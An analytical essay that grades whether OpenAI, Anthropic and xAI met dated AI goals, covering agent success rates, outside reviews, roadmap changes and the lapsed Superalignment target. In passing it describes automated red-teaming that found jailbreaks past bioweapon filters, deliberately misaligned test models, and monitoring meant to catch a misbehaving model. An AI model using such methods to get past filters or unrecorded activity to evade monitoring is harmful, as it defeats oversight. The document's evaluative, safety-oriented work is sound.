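In October, agents' success rate fell by about a quarter, from 46% to 35%, when the tasks doubled in length. If it fell by the same proportion with each further doubling, agents would finish about 27% of tasks of 8 to 16 hours on their own, and about 20% of tasks of 16 to 32 hours. The same rough calculation for March gives about 4% for tasks of 16 to 32 hours. The true figures could be quite different, since researchers may delegate only the long tasks that suit agents. October also came after the deadline, and the success rates were probably lower when OpenAI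 made its claim in early September.

Longer tasks are harder partly because they combine different types of work. To test a change to a training method, for example, an agent might have to build some infrastructure, launch a run, monitor it and analyse the results. If it succeeded at each stage at the rate in the table, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four only 7% of the time (0.43 × 0.35 × 0.79 × 0.58). That estimate is probably too low, since an agent that understands an experiment well enough to build it should be better at analysing it. But a researcher who repaired each failed stage could complete the whole experiment with the same agent, so an agent that is useless on a three-day task by itself can still be valuable with a supervisor.

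### How much direction an intern may need

Suppose a task would take a skilled researcher 24 hours. If she spends an hour explaining it to an agent, an hour answering questions and an hour checking the result, she has delegated it and saved 21 hours. If she spends 15 hours finding errors and rewriting code, she has done the job herself with a helpful tool. Both cases would count as "human direction", but only the first sounds like having an intern.

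If the phrase allows the researcher only to set the task and collect the result, OpenAI probably missed its goal. A system that finished one such task in five would be a poor intern, even though it could try several times. If it allows unlimited help, even a fairly weak coding assistant could pass, because the researcher would supply whatever the assistant lacked. The most ordinary reading allows the help a supervisor would give a competent human intern.

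OpenAI's claim looks much better if successes with human help count. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data involved an intervention, so including them more than doubles the total. If the same were true in October, and both reports counted interventions the same way, an unaided success rate of 35% would imply an overall rate above 70%. The share needing help has probably fallen as the agents have improved, so 70% may be too high. The reports don't include how much time people spent helping.

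Anthropic describes supervision more precisely in its own figures. It says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, which, according to Infobae, means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously. Anthropic also graded this itself, but "most of a task" at least sets a rough limit on how much of the work the human does.

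The strongest evidence that OpenAI's agents are worth supervising comes from the researchers who supervise them. In a small internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. In a separate survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. People who value an agent that highly would presumably not trade it for an ordinary intern. But they may value its speed and constant availability more than its ability to complete a three-day task, and the headcount trade was hypothetical.

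### What outside reviewers have found at Anthropic

METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's evidence about AI research. Neither covers OpenAI, but they show what an outside grader might have added. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research risk. The review criticised a staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. OpenAI's poll of 28 people raises the same doubts.

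For its second, more thorough review, METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to staff, internal data and results from unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, staff using the most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because staff answered quickly and because faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast. It also found that AI was mainly assisting people and not yet contributing fully autonomously, though it saw signs that this could change soon.

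Even so, the public can't check much of this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and that METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is still an improvement because METR has much less reason to flatter the company.

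Experts also disagree about how much of the acceleration in METR's data came from AI. METR attributed about 80% to it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because he thinks Anthropic would have bought more computing power for experiments as its researchers became more productive. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone would raise the rate of progress by 46%, while doubling both would double it. AI's effect on OpenAI's count of experiments per researcher is also hard to isolate, since both agents and computing power were increasing.

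Checking the intern claim would be simpler than measuring how fast a whole lab is progressing. A reviewer would need to know which tasks the agents attempted, whether they succeeded and how long people spent helping them. OpenAI could let METR or a similar organisation inspect the records and publish only the totals, which would keep private what the experiments were about and how its models work.

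### Whether to accept the claim

There is a good case for accepting OpenAI's claim that it met the goal. OpenAI kept the task length that Pachocki had given six months earlier, and nobody should expect an intern to work without supervision. The company never claimed that the system could choose research questions or judge which results to pursue. KultureGeek similarly distinguishes an intern, who works on a bounded problem, from an autonomous researcher, who would have to find the problem. OpenAI could have publicized only the figure of 3.1 workdays, but it also published figures that weaken its case, including the frequency of interventions and the 25% success rate on one type of code.

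OpenAI's claim covers tasks that take a few days, but its headline evidence covers tasks that take less than a day. OpenAI didn't add "under human direction" to the definition until the post that declared success, and it hasn't said how much direction people gave. An AI did much of the grading, and OpenAI hasn't said how often that AI makes mistakes. The company also benefits from declaring success, because meeting this goal on time makes the 2028 goal look more realistic.

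The claim is probably true if it means that OpenAI has a system that can do several days' worth of bounded research work with ordinary supervision, but probably false for most such tasks if the system has to do them "by itself". A careful grader should so far record the goal as "plausible but not demonstrated". OpenAI could change that by publishing the success rate on tasks of two to four days and the hours people spent on them. If agents completed most of those tasks, and people spent less than a fifth of the time they would have needed to do the work themselves, it would be unreasonable not to grade the goal as met.

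### What OpenAI should have fixed in October 2025

The argument over "under human direction" would have been much shorter if OpenAI had published a test when it announced the goal. The details below describe one possible test, and OpenAI could have chosen other numbers.

| What the criterion had to settle | A workable version |
|---|---|
| Length and number of tasks | 60 tasks in AI research, each taking a skilled researcher two to four days |
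| Type of work | Most tasks combine writing code, running an experiment and analysing it; no task is only monitoring or answering questions |
| Choice of tasks | Outside researchers pick them and keep them secret until the test |
| Human help | Up to three hours per task for instructions, questions and checking; no writing code or supplying the method |
| Pass mark | At least half the tasks, and no fewer than human interns complete with the same help |
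| Unclear results | Count as failures |
| Judges | Outside experts who don't know whether a person or an AI did the work |
| Deadline and publication | The system takes the test by 30 September 2026, and OpenAI publishes the result either way |

Sixty tasks would be enough for a useful answer. If the system completed 38 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would begin just above 50%. If it completed exactly 30, the interval would run from about 38% to 62%, and OpenAI could say that the system had passed, but by too small a margin to be sure. Having human interns attempt the same tasks would take at least 180 working days, since each task takes a skilled researcher about three days. That would be expensive for a university, but OpenAI could afford it, since its median researcher uses $2,400 worth of agent time a day.

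OpenAI might object that it couldn't have known in October 2025 how its staff would be using agents a year later. Staff now run many agents at once, for example, and a test of one agent working on one task could miss much of the agents' value. OpenAI could have allowed for revisions to the test, provided it published each one with a reason before any system took the revised test. If the system had still failed, OpenAI could have reported the failure and then argued that its agents were useful in ways the test didn't measure, and readers would have known that the argument came after the result.

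## Reading moved and retired goals: Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

OpenAI kept the same date for its research intern from the announcement until it declared success. Anthropic has left unchanged only two of the original eight goals it set in its Frontier Safety Roadmap in February 2026. Readers have to judge whether each change was sensible planning or a way to avoid admitting failure.

Anthropic keeps a log on the Roadmap page, with 12 entries dated from 2 April to 19 October 2026. It also archives the full wording of each earlier version, so anyone can compare what the company promised with what it later said it had done. The table tracks the original eight goals, the two projects that grew out of the first one, and the two goals that Anthropic added in October.

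| Goal | First due | What happened | When Anthropic said so | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Declared complete; two projects began | 2 April | It had chosen and started them |
| Moonshot: secure research environment, Phase 1 | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" | 5 May; 19 October | Another security goal took the resources |
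| Moonshot: prototype of "provable inference" | 30 September 2026 | Declared achieved and renamed | 19 October | The old name suggested too narrow an approach |
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no new goal followed | 2 April; 5 May | Other internal processes would drive the work |
| Roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared met | 8 July | Its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the goal |
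| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Reworded, then retired after partial completion | 10 July; 19 October | Clearer language; then time to reflect on which alignment goals work best |
| Internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Declared met as of 6 October | 19 October | Its automated system matched or beat the best human entries |
| Automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | No change | – | – |
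| "Eyes on everything" monitoring | 1 January 2027 | No change | – | – |
| "Leveling up" security across the board | 1 July 2027 | Expanded to cover datacentres and platform security | 19 October | Anthropic is building more of its own datacentres |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | New | 19 October | Replaces the policy roadmap |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | New | 19 October | Replaces the policy roadmap |

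### Goals that Anthropic declared met

The data-retention report concerned customers whose conversations Anthropic agrees not to store. Storing nothing protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to detect, so the company wanted better principles for deciding who gets this arrangement. It sent the report to its leaders three days early. In the summary of the goal, Anthropic had said it would use the report to set new Roadmap goals. In the details, it had also allowed itself the option of announcing within six weeks that it wasn't setting one, and on 5 May it made that announcement. This met the detailed terms, but anyone who had read only the summary would have expected a new goal. Without one, outsiders also got no date for checking whether Anthropic's practices had improved.

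Anthropic declared the policy roadmap met a week after its due date. It is unclear from the log whether the framework came out late or only the announcement did, and a week hardly matters for a document of this sort. Outsiders can check this goal more easily than any other on the list, because they can read the framework and decide whether its proposals are "ambitious". Anthropic then took 103 days to set the replacement policy goals it had promised.

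The most impressive result is in red-teaming, which means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's goal was to match the outsiders it pays through a "bug bounty". It built an automated system and tested it on eight questions from the bounties, against three generations of its filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

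Luck can't plausibly explain this. The 24 comparisons aren't independent, because the same questions recur, but the system won at least two of the three comparisons on every question. If each question were a coin toss, the chance of that would be 1 in 256.

The comparison is narrower than the goal, though. Anthropic planned to test filters for chemical and biological weapons, but it reports results only for biological ones. It also compared the system with the best single submission, whereas the goal was to match the participants' collective ability. Hundreds of people may find many different ways past a filter, and a system that finds the strongest one could still miss most of the rest. Anthropic judges its findings "more substantial in aggregate", which is the test it set in February, but it has promised only a fuller blog post, with no date. Anthropic has probably met the goal, and that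 post should show how many different jailbreaks each side found.

### What to ask when a goal changes

The finished goals already show why a status such as "complete" needs checking against the original text. For a goal that a lab has moved or retired, a reader needs to know more:

- **Did the lab announce the change before the date or after it?** Advance notice helps people who planned around the date, and shows that someone at the lab was keeping track. After the date, the lab knows how the work turned out and can choose an explanation to suit.
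- **Was the reason a change of priorities, new knowledge, or inability?** A lab that cites priorities should name the work that came first. One that cites new knowledge should say what it learned. Inability is the least flattering reason, so readers can usually believe it.
- **Did the content shrink?** A goal can keep its name and date and still lose part of what it promised.
- **Did a new goal replace it?** Without one, outsiders no longer have a date on which to ask about the work.
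- **Can an outsider check the result?** If not, the other answers depend on the lab's word.

Announcing a result late is a fairly minor fault if the lab then reports it in full. Shrinking a goal that nobody outside the lab can check is much worse, because the lab can then report success whatever happened.

### The moonshot projects

Anthropic's moonshots are ambitious security projects meant to protect the company against the world's best-resourced attackers. In February, it listed several candidates, including continuous vetting of staff in sensitive roles. It said it would start one to three of them by 1 April, and it started two.

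The first project was a very small simulation of how the company would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical protection. Phase 1 required only an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. The second project was a way to "sign" a model's outputs so that Anthropic could trace them to a particular set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If attackers secretly altered the model, its outputs would no longer match the weights Anthropic had approved.

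On 5 May, ten days before Phase 1 was due, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September. It had originally allowed 43 days for the work and now added 138, mainly because it had moved resources to the "leveling up" goal, which it expected to do more for safety. As reasons for a delay go, this is a good one, because the competing safety work has its own public date and readers can ask in July 2027 whether the diverted effort produced results. The new date was also within the six months that Anthropic had allowed in February for each project to answer its main questions.

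Anthropic also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. This is new information, but it is a weaker reason for delay, because Phase 1 was a low-effort way to find out whether the idea was feasible, and doubts about that are normally a reason to find out sooner. Anthropic did keep the study, which it hoped would give it a more confident view.

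For almost three months, the page gave two dates for Phase 1, with 15 September in the main text and 30 September in the log. On 29 July, Anthropic changed the main text to 30 September and called the earlier date a typo. A copy of the page from June already has 30 September in its log, which supports the company's explanation over the possibility that it quietly extended the deadline. Saving dated copies of a lab's goals is useful for checking corrections like this one.

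On 19 October, 19 days after the new deadline, Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the first project. It said it had made the inventory and gone beyond Phase 1 by building prototype environments to measure how much extreme security would slow its staff. But it had not focused on the physical controls, "in favor of other work".

Whether the goal shrank depends on whether Anthropic was grading Phase 1 or the whole project. Phase 1 didn't require anyone to build physical controls, which were part of the wider project. No finished analysis of costs and timelines appears in the log, although the productivity tests would contribute to one. "Broadly achieved" is therefore fair for Phase 1 but generous for the whole project, and separate grades would have been clearer.

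Anthropic also gave a vaguer reason in October than in May, when it named the competing work. The October reason, "other work", could mean a more urgent security project or a product launch. On the same day, Anthropic added datacentre physical security to the "leveling up" goal, so it hasn't abandoned physical protection. It's unclear from the log whether the new item covers the controls Anthropic left out.

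The signing project produced a prototype that runs on Anthropic's live systems. The company also began signing all of its internal model traffic, and caught one rare, harmless fault. It has since renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification", because mathematical proof is only one way to be confident that nobody has tampered with the outputs. The change is sensible, but the original goal was to sign outputs "provably". Outsiders can't tell how much assurance the new method gives, though Anthropic has a good reason to keep those details from attackers.

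Neither project has a new dated goal of its own. Anthropic says it has begun putting the controls from its inventory into production and plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". Mathur reported on 1 December, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, that the company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. If these clusters came from the moonshot project, it did more good than the cautious log entry suggests, and Anthropic was right to continue it in May.

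### The alignment goal that Anthropic retired

The alignment goal was to make sure that Anthropic's training methods and models were consistent with Claude's Constitution, the company's description of the character and principles it wants Claude to have. The goal was due on 1 October, and Anthropic retired it 18 days later.

| What Anthropic planned | What it reported on 19 October |
|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution in line with the one used in training | Done, and will continue |
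| Check a representative sample of training data against the Constitution | Done at first, then dropped as a routine |
| Assess models systematically for alignment | Done for all the models it assesses, with the Constitution as a core measure |
| Use interpretability to learn more than behavioural tests can show | Interpretability evidence is in all recent system cards |
| "Thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models are aligned | Done, but less extensively than intended |

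Anthropic had already changed one part of the goal in July. It had originally planned to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In the new version, the 90 days start when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the updated text. If the company revised the document on 1 January and deployed a model trained on it on 1 May, the first wording would set a publication deadline of 1 April and the second a deadline of 30 July. There is a good case for the later date, since the public mainly needs to know which principles the models in use were trained on. But Anthropic logged the change as a clarification, even though it can also give the company more time.

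Anthropic's reason for dropping the data checks was that they had found nothing its existing reviews weren't already catching. When it recently repeated the checks on a sample, they again found nothing. It makes sense to stop a routine that never adds anything, but a clean result could mean either that the data were sound or that the checks and the other reviews had the same blind spots. The goal covered only serious inconsistencies that Claude could detect, so Claude's blind spots would affect the result. Anthropic could test for blind spots by planting bad examples in the data, much as researchers plant flaws in models to test auditing tools. Its log doesn't mention such a test.

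Anthropic may also have fallen short of its interpretability goal, which was to get "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". A system card can feature interpretability without meeting that goal. Anthropic reports how widely it used the methods, but not whether they found anything that behavioural tests had missed.

Anthropic gave no reason for doing less red-teaming than it intended. In February, it had "high confidence" in the parts of the assessment goal that didn't involve interpretability, which seem to include the red-teaming. This work, which can involve running the usual assessment on models with planted flaws, also matters for the company's wider safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses the company's experience with deliberately harmful training as one argument that its models have no severe hidden misalignment. On that evidence alone, the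 report calls such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". More tests of this kind could have strengthened the argument or exposed a problem with it.

In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Two months later, it retired its only dated alignment goal, leaving only a plan to keep a document up to date. The timing makes the retirement harder to accept. Anthropic says it wants more time to think about which goals are most effective and will publish more about this, but it set no date for doing so.

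Anthropic's scaling policy says that Roadmaps will include concrete plans for alignment, but the alignment section has had no dated goal since October. The company is still working on alignment, and Mathur reports that it is moving more than 100 additional employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. If shared public targets help teams coordinate, as Anthropic believes, one would be especially useful with so many people joining.

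Anthropic deserves credit for calling the goal retired, because doing so admitted a shortfall that outsiders might never have noticed. Most parts of the goal were at least partly done, so Anthropic could have written "broadly achieved", as it did for the moonshots. A careful record would still list the goal as partly met on 1 October and then retired, because retiring a goal after its due date doesn't change the result on that date.

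### Retired work that is still on the list

Further down the same page, Anthropic lists what it expects to have accomplished by the time AI can automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research, possibly in early 2027. The list still includes "systematic alignment audits and other measures for upholding Claude's Constitution". Anthropic probably forgot to update the list, since it also still refers to "provable inference", a name the company dropped in October.

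The scaling policy contains a more serious version of the same mismatch. It says Anthropic "will" conduct systematic alignment assessments that make meaningful use of interpretability and adversarial red-teaming, in connection with models that can automate research. It also says Anthropic's "eyes on everything" monitoring will check for training data that conflicts with the public Constitution. Anthropic's plans therefore still include most of what it retired, and even a version of the data check it no longer runs routinely.

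Someone reading the policy would think this work was on its way, but according to the log, Anthropic was reconsidering its approach. Both could be right, since a company can continue the work without a separate goal for it. But Anthropic should say which parts it still expects to have in place by early 2027. Otherwise, it could cite the policy when critics say it has dropped the work, and the log when they say the work is late.

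### Anthropic's rule against weakening goals

Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious because it "simply can't execute". Nothing in the log openly breaks this rule, because Anthropic never wrote that it had tried to do something and failed. It attributed the Phase 1 delay mainly to another goal, the end of the data checks to what it had learned, and the missing physical controls to other work.

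A company can describe almost any failure to execute as a choice of priorities. If a project needs ten engineers and has four, the team can't finish on time, but the company could have moved six people from elsewhere, so it can truthfully say that it put other work first. The Roadmap is supposed to help safety work get staff when other projects need the same people, so a reader needs to know which work took priority over the goal. The May delay is consistent with that purpose because the work that took priority was another safety goal. Anthropic hasn't given enough information to tell whether the same is true for the physical controls and the red-teaming.

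Anthropic faced a similar question before it had a Roadmap. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the extra days had improved the tests, and its new policy extended the interval to six months to prevent rushed work. Anthropic was honest about a trivial delay and gave a plausible reason for the change, but it also doubled the time allowed after missing a deadline. Similar cases are likely, because people often discover that a deadline was too tight by missing it.

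Retiring the alignment goal comes closest to breaking the rule. Anthropic did less than it had intended on one part of the goal, did not explain why, and then removed the goal without replacing it. This may have been a sincere rethink, but to show that, Anthropic would need to set a new alignment goal that is at least as demanding, or explain what it learned that made the old one a poor use of effort.

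### How much outsiders can check

Anthropic's log is much better than what OpenAI provides for its automated researcher, which OpenAI redescribed in June without saying so. Anthropic dates its changes, usually gives reasons, and quotes its own earlier standards. The archive often contains the evidence needed to criticise Anthropic, including the confidence levels it stated in advance.

However, its updates come in batches. The log has no entries between 29 July and 19 October, although two deadlines passed in that time. Anthropic then posted five updates at once, so the strong red-teaming result appeared beside the retired alignment goal. Nothing suggests that Anthropic delayed the bad news until it had good news to soften it, but a short notice on each due date would remove that suspicion.

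Anthropic also redacts parts of the public Roadmap, saying this protects intellectual property and keeps information from attackers. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust get the complete version. Staff can therefore notice if a public grade is misleading, and they have a channel for reporting violations of the policy. Outside readers have to judge a goal without knowing whether Anthropic removed some of its details.

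The larger limit is that Anthropic grades itself. It decides what "broadly achieved" means and which evidence to publish. It is sometimes willing to lower its own marks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised a risk rating in its February Risk Report from very low to low after discovering that it had left its filters off on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. This is good evidence of honesty, but the wrong rating stood for about six months because Anthropic didn't know about the problem and outsiders had no way to find it.

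An outside grader can catch a different kind of mistake. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found fault with the reasoning in that same February report, which the company had already reviewed. Nobody has publicly reviewed the Roadmap grades in this way. Under Anthropic's policy, once its models can automate AI research, the company will report on the status of the moonshots, monitoring, alignment assessments and red-teaming, and at least one independent expert will review the report. Outside review would be easier to start now, while the list is short and the evidence is recent.

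GovAI notes that Anthropic itself says falling short of its goals would "reflect poorly" on the company. That can deter Anthropic only if readers can recognise a shortfall. Mowshowitz suspected from the start that Anthropic kept these goals out of the policy itself because it expected to update them. Changing the goals does less damage when each update includes the old text, the reason for the change and some evidence of what was done. Anthropic already supplies the old text and usually the reason.

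The next Risk Report should add to the record, because it has to cover changes to the Roadmap and any missed goals. Anthropic published the last one on 14 August and allows itself up to six months between reports, so the next is due by about 14 February 2027. A report can be at most 30 days out of date when published, so one published at the deadline would have to cover every goal due by mid-January. If Anthropic publishes in December instead, it could leave the January results for a report as late as June.

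### Goals due by mid-January 2027

| Due | Goal | What would show that Anthropic met it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Publish a policy proposal on embedded third-party evaluators | The text covers how governments can support them, who pays, what access they need and how they stay independent |
| 1 January 2027 | Automate investigations of attacks that misuse Claude | The system investigates possible cyber attacks on some products with little or no human help, and its findings are usually right |
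| 1 January 2027 | Move toward "eyes on everything" | Central records cover all critical AI development work, and AI searches them for threats |
| 15 January 2027 | Publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development | A proposal, or an explanation of why Anthropic decided against one |

Anthropic can meet the last goal with either a proposal or an explanation, so it would miss the goal only by offering neither. It also allowed itself to substitute an explanation for the follow-up to the data-retention report, and did so. An explanation could be useful, but it isn't equivalent to a proposal.

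Amodei discussed some of the same topics in an essay on 30 November. Mathur reports that he proposed legislation with five elements, including embedded evaluators with employee-like access and measures to control the pace of development. Anthropic might decide that the essay satisfies one or both of its policy goals, just as it decided in July that an existing framework satisfied the earlier goal. The essay should count toward the goal on evaluators only if it also answers the questions about funding and independence that Anthropic set for itself.

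The two January safety goals will be harder to judge from outside. As with OpenAI's intern, whether the investigation goal is met depends heavily on how much human involvement counts as "minimal". Anthropic should publish how many investigations the system completed, how often people stepped in and how often its conclusions were wrong. For the monitoring goal, the important figure is the share of critical work that the records cover, since an intruder or a misbehaving model would benefit most from activity that isn't recorded.

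These goals fall due while Anthropic is holding back its newest models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused their general release so that safety and security could keep up. Mathur adds that the company has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. The monitoring is meant to detect tampering with this kind of training. If the monitoring goal slips past 1 January, Anthropic should say whether it will start training without the monitoring.

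## Judging a goal that lapses: OpenAI's four-year Superalignment target

OpenAI's Superalignment target is harder to judge than Anthropic's alignment goal. Anthropic said that it had retired its goal, so readers could ask what it had finished and why it had stopped. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year into a four-year plan, but another team could take over the goal, and the July 2027 deadline is still seven months away. Anyone tracking the target has to decide whether OpenAI is still pursuing it elsewhere in the company, and whether it's fair to call it missed before the deadline.

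### What OpenAI planned to do in four years

OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to align increasingly capable systems. In its July 2023 announcement, OpenAI listed what it needed to do before it could trust the first such researcher. It had to find a way to train models on tasks that people can't judge well, partly by having AI systems help evaluate other AI systems, and to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in a model's internals. It would also train misaligned models on purpose to confirm that its techniques caught the worst kinds of misalignment. Sheshadri and colleagues later tested auditing tools in much the same way.

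OpenAI said in a footnote that success would mean providing "evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community". It didn't say who belongs to that community or how many of them it had to convince, but it gave the final judgement to people outside the company. OpenAI could declare its research intern finished by its own measurements, but declaring this goal met that way would mean ignoring the footnote. If OpenAI couldn't reach a very high level of confidence, it hoped its findings would let the company and everyone else "plan appropriately".

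The team published some research. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, describes a December 2023 paper on experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one. The weaker model stood in for people, who would one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The work was relevant to the first part of the plan but was far from producing an automated researcher. One of Kahn's sources said a lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

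### How the team ended

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike. As a board member, Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. According to Kahn's sources, the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. Both leaders left OpenAI in the same week of May 2024. The company then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the team's work would become part of OpenAI's broader research.

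Explaining his resignation publicly, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had spent months "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Five of Kahn's sources supported this account and said the shortage grew worse after the boardroom fight. Another source said it had existed from the start. The timing matters because a shortage that began in November could have been a side effect of Sutskever's quarrel with Altman, whereas one that began in July would mean OpenAI was neglecting its pledge almost as soon as it had made it.

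Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and needed to "keep elevating" safety work to match each new model. They called for rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this as a shift from working out how to make much more powerful models safe to testing the ones OpenAI was developing. The original team had also wanted to experiment on existing models, but only to learn about superintelligence. OpenAI could test every new model carefully without ever attempting the problem it had given itself four years to solve.

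### The pledge of computing power

OpenAI's promise of computing power was difficult to check because the company never explained how to count the 20%, though such a promise should be easier to check than a scientific result. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have given the team very little until July 2026 and still kept its promise.

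In practice, the team got its share from a general budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and that share was far below what the team expected. The team could also request extra capacity between budgets, but managers routinely refused. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

The gap between what the team received and 20% is weaker evidence than it seems. The team existed for about ten and a half months, or 22% of the four years, so at an even pace it would have received a little over 4% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, it actually received around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That is less than half of what an even pace would have provided, if both percentages are shares of the same total. The refusals are stronger evidence, because if OpenAI had planned to provide most of the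 computing power later, it could have told the team when to expect it, and Leike would have had less reason to resign over the shortage.

The pledge also became easier to keep over time, because OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it owned or had ordered by July 2023. If the company's computing power tripled every year, that amount would be only about 0.7% of its total three years later. Scarcity might explain why managers refused the team's requests in early 2024, but it would be a poor excuse for failing to deliver the rest by July 2027.

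In the US Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), five senators asked Altman whether the company would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage it was giving to safety research. OpenAI replied within ten days, and Altman added a post of his own, which NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* reproduces. The pledge had changed by then:

| Date | Speaker | 20% of what | For what | Over what period |
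|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI | Computing power "secured to date" | "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" | Four years |
| 22 July 2024 | Five senators | "its computing resources" | "research on AI safety" | None given |
| Late July 2024 | OpenAI's reply, as NDTV paraphrases it | Its computing resources | Safety-related research | "multiple years" |
| 1 August 2024 | Altman | "the computing resources" | "safety efforts across the entire company" | None given |

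Altman introduced his version with "as we said last july", which is partly fair. In the announcement, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so it had never reserved all the computing power for that team. It had, however, reserved the computing power for one problem, aligning superintelligence. It described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation, as separate from the new team's work. "Safety efforts across the entire company" could include all of that, so OpenAI could meet Altman's version by counting work it was already doing, without devoting any more computing power to superintelligence.

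The senators made this easier, because their question had replaced "superintelligence alignment" with "AI safety". Anyone who asks a lab about an old pledge should quote it exactly, or the lab can answer a looser question.

### What became of the goal itself

The senators asked OpenAI twelve numbered questions in their letter, but not whether it still aimed to solve superintelligence alignment by July 2027. They did ask about the compute pledge, probably because insiders had told a reporter that OpenAI was breaking it and because a percentage is easy to ask about. The alignment goal still had three years to run, and OpenAI had already warned that it might not succeed.

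Some of the work has continued. When OpenAI reassigned the team's remaining staff, it kept most of them, at least at first, and it wants its automated AI researcher, due by March 2028, to work on alignment. That is close to the central idea of the 2023 plan. But under that plan, OpenAI would build the automated researcher first, then use it to align superintelligence, and finish by July 2027. It now expects to have the researcher about eight months after that deadline. An earlier system, such as the research intern, might do enough alignment work to make up the difference. Still, OpenAI would be unlikely to schedule its main tool for after July 2027 if it were still planning to meet that deadline.

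OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, doesn't write as if a solution were close either. He called for slowdowns in September 2026 because he thought no lab had solved alignment well enough to go on at full speed for much longer. If he is unconvinced, OpenAI can't yet have convinced the wider community its footnote refers to.

The four-year goal has therefore probably lapsed, although OpenAI still does alignment research. This judgement would be wrong if OpenAI repeated the July 2027 date and explained how it expected to meet it. If OpenAI openly gave up the date, the goal would be retired, and readers would at least know when OpenAI had stopped aiming for it.

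### xAI's three-month update

A dated goal should be much simpler to judge when the result is a document. In February 2025, xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework for managing the risks of its future models. It planned "to release an updated version of this policy within three months." The draft was dated 10 February, so the update was due on 10 May. xAI then reissued the draft with the same sentence and a date of 20 February, which, read literally, moved the deadline to 20 May. Anyone recording such a goal should immediately convert "within three months" into a calendar date, because otherwise the deadline can move whenever the lab reissues the document.

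xAI hadn't promised a final version, but the draft depended heavily on the next one. Its table of safety thresholds contained entries such as "X%", with an example in brackets, and xAI said it would choose the real numbers in a future version. It also admitted that its plans for preventing loss of control over an AI system were "not yet fully developed".

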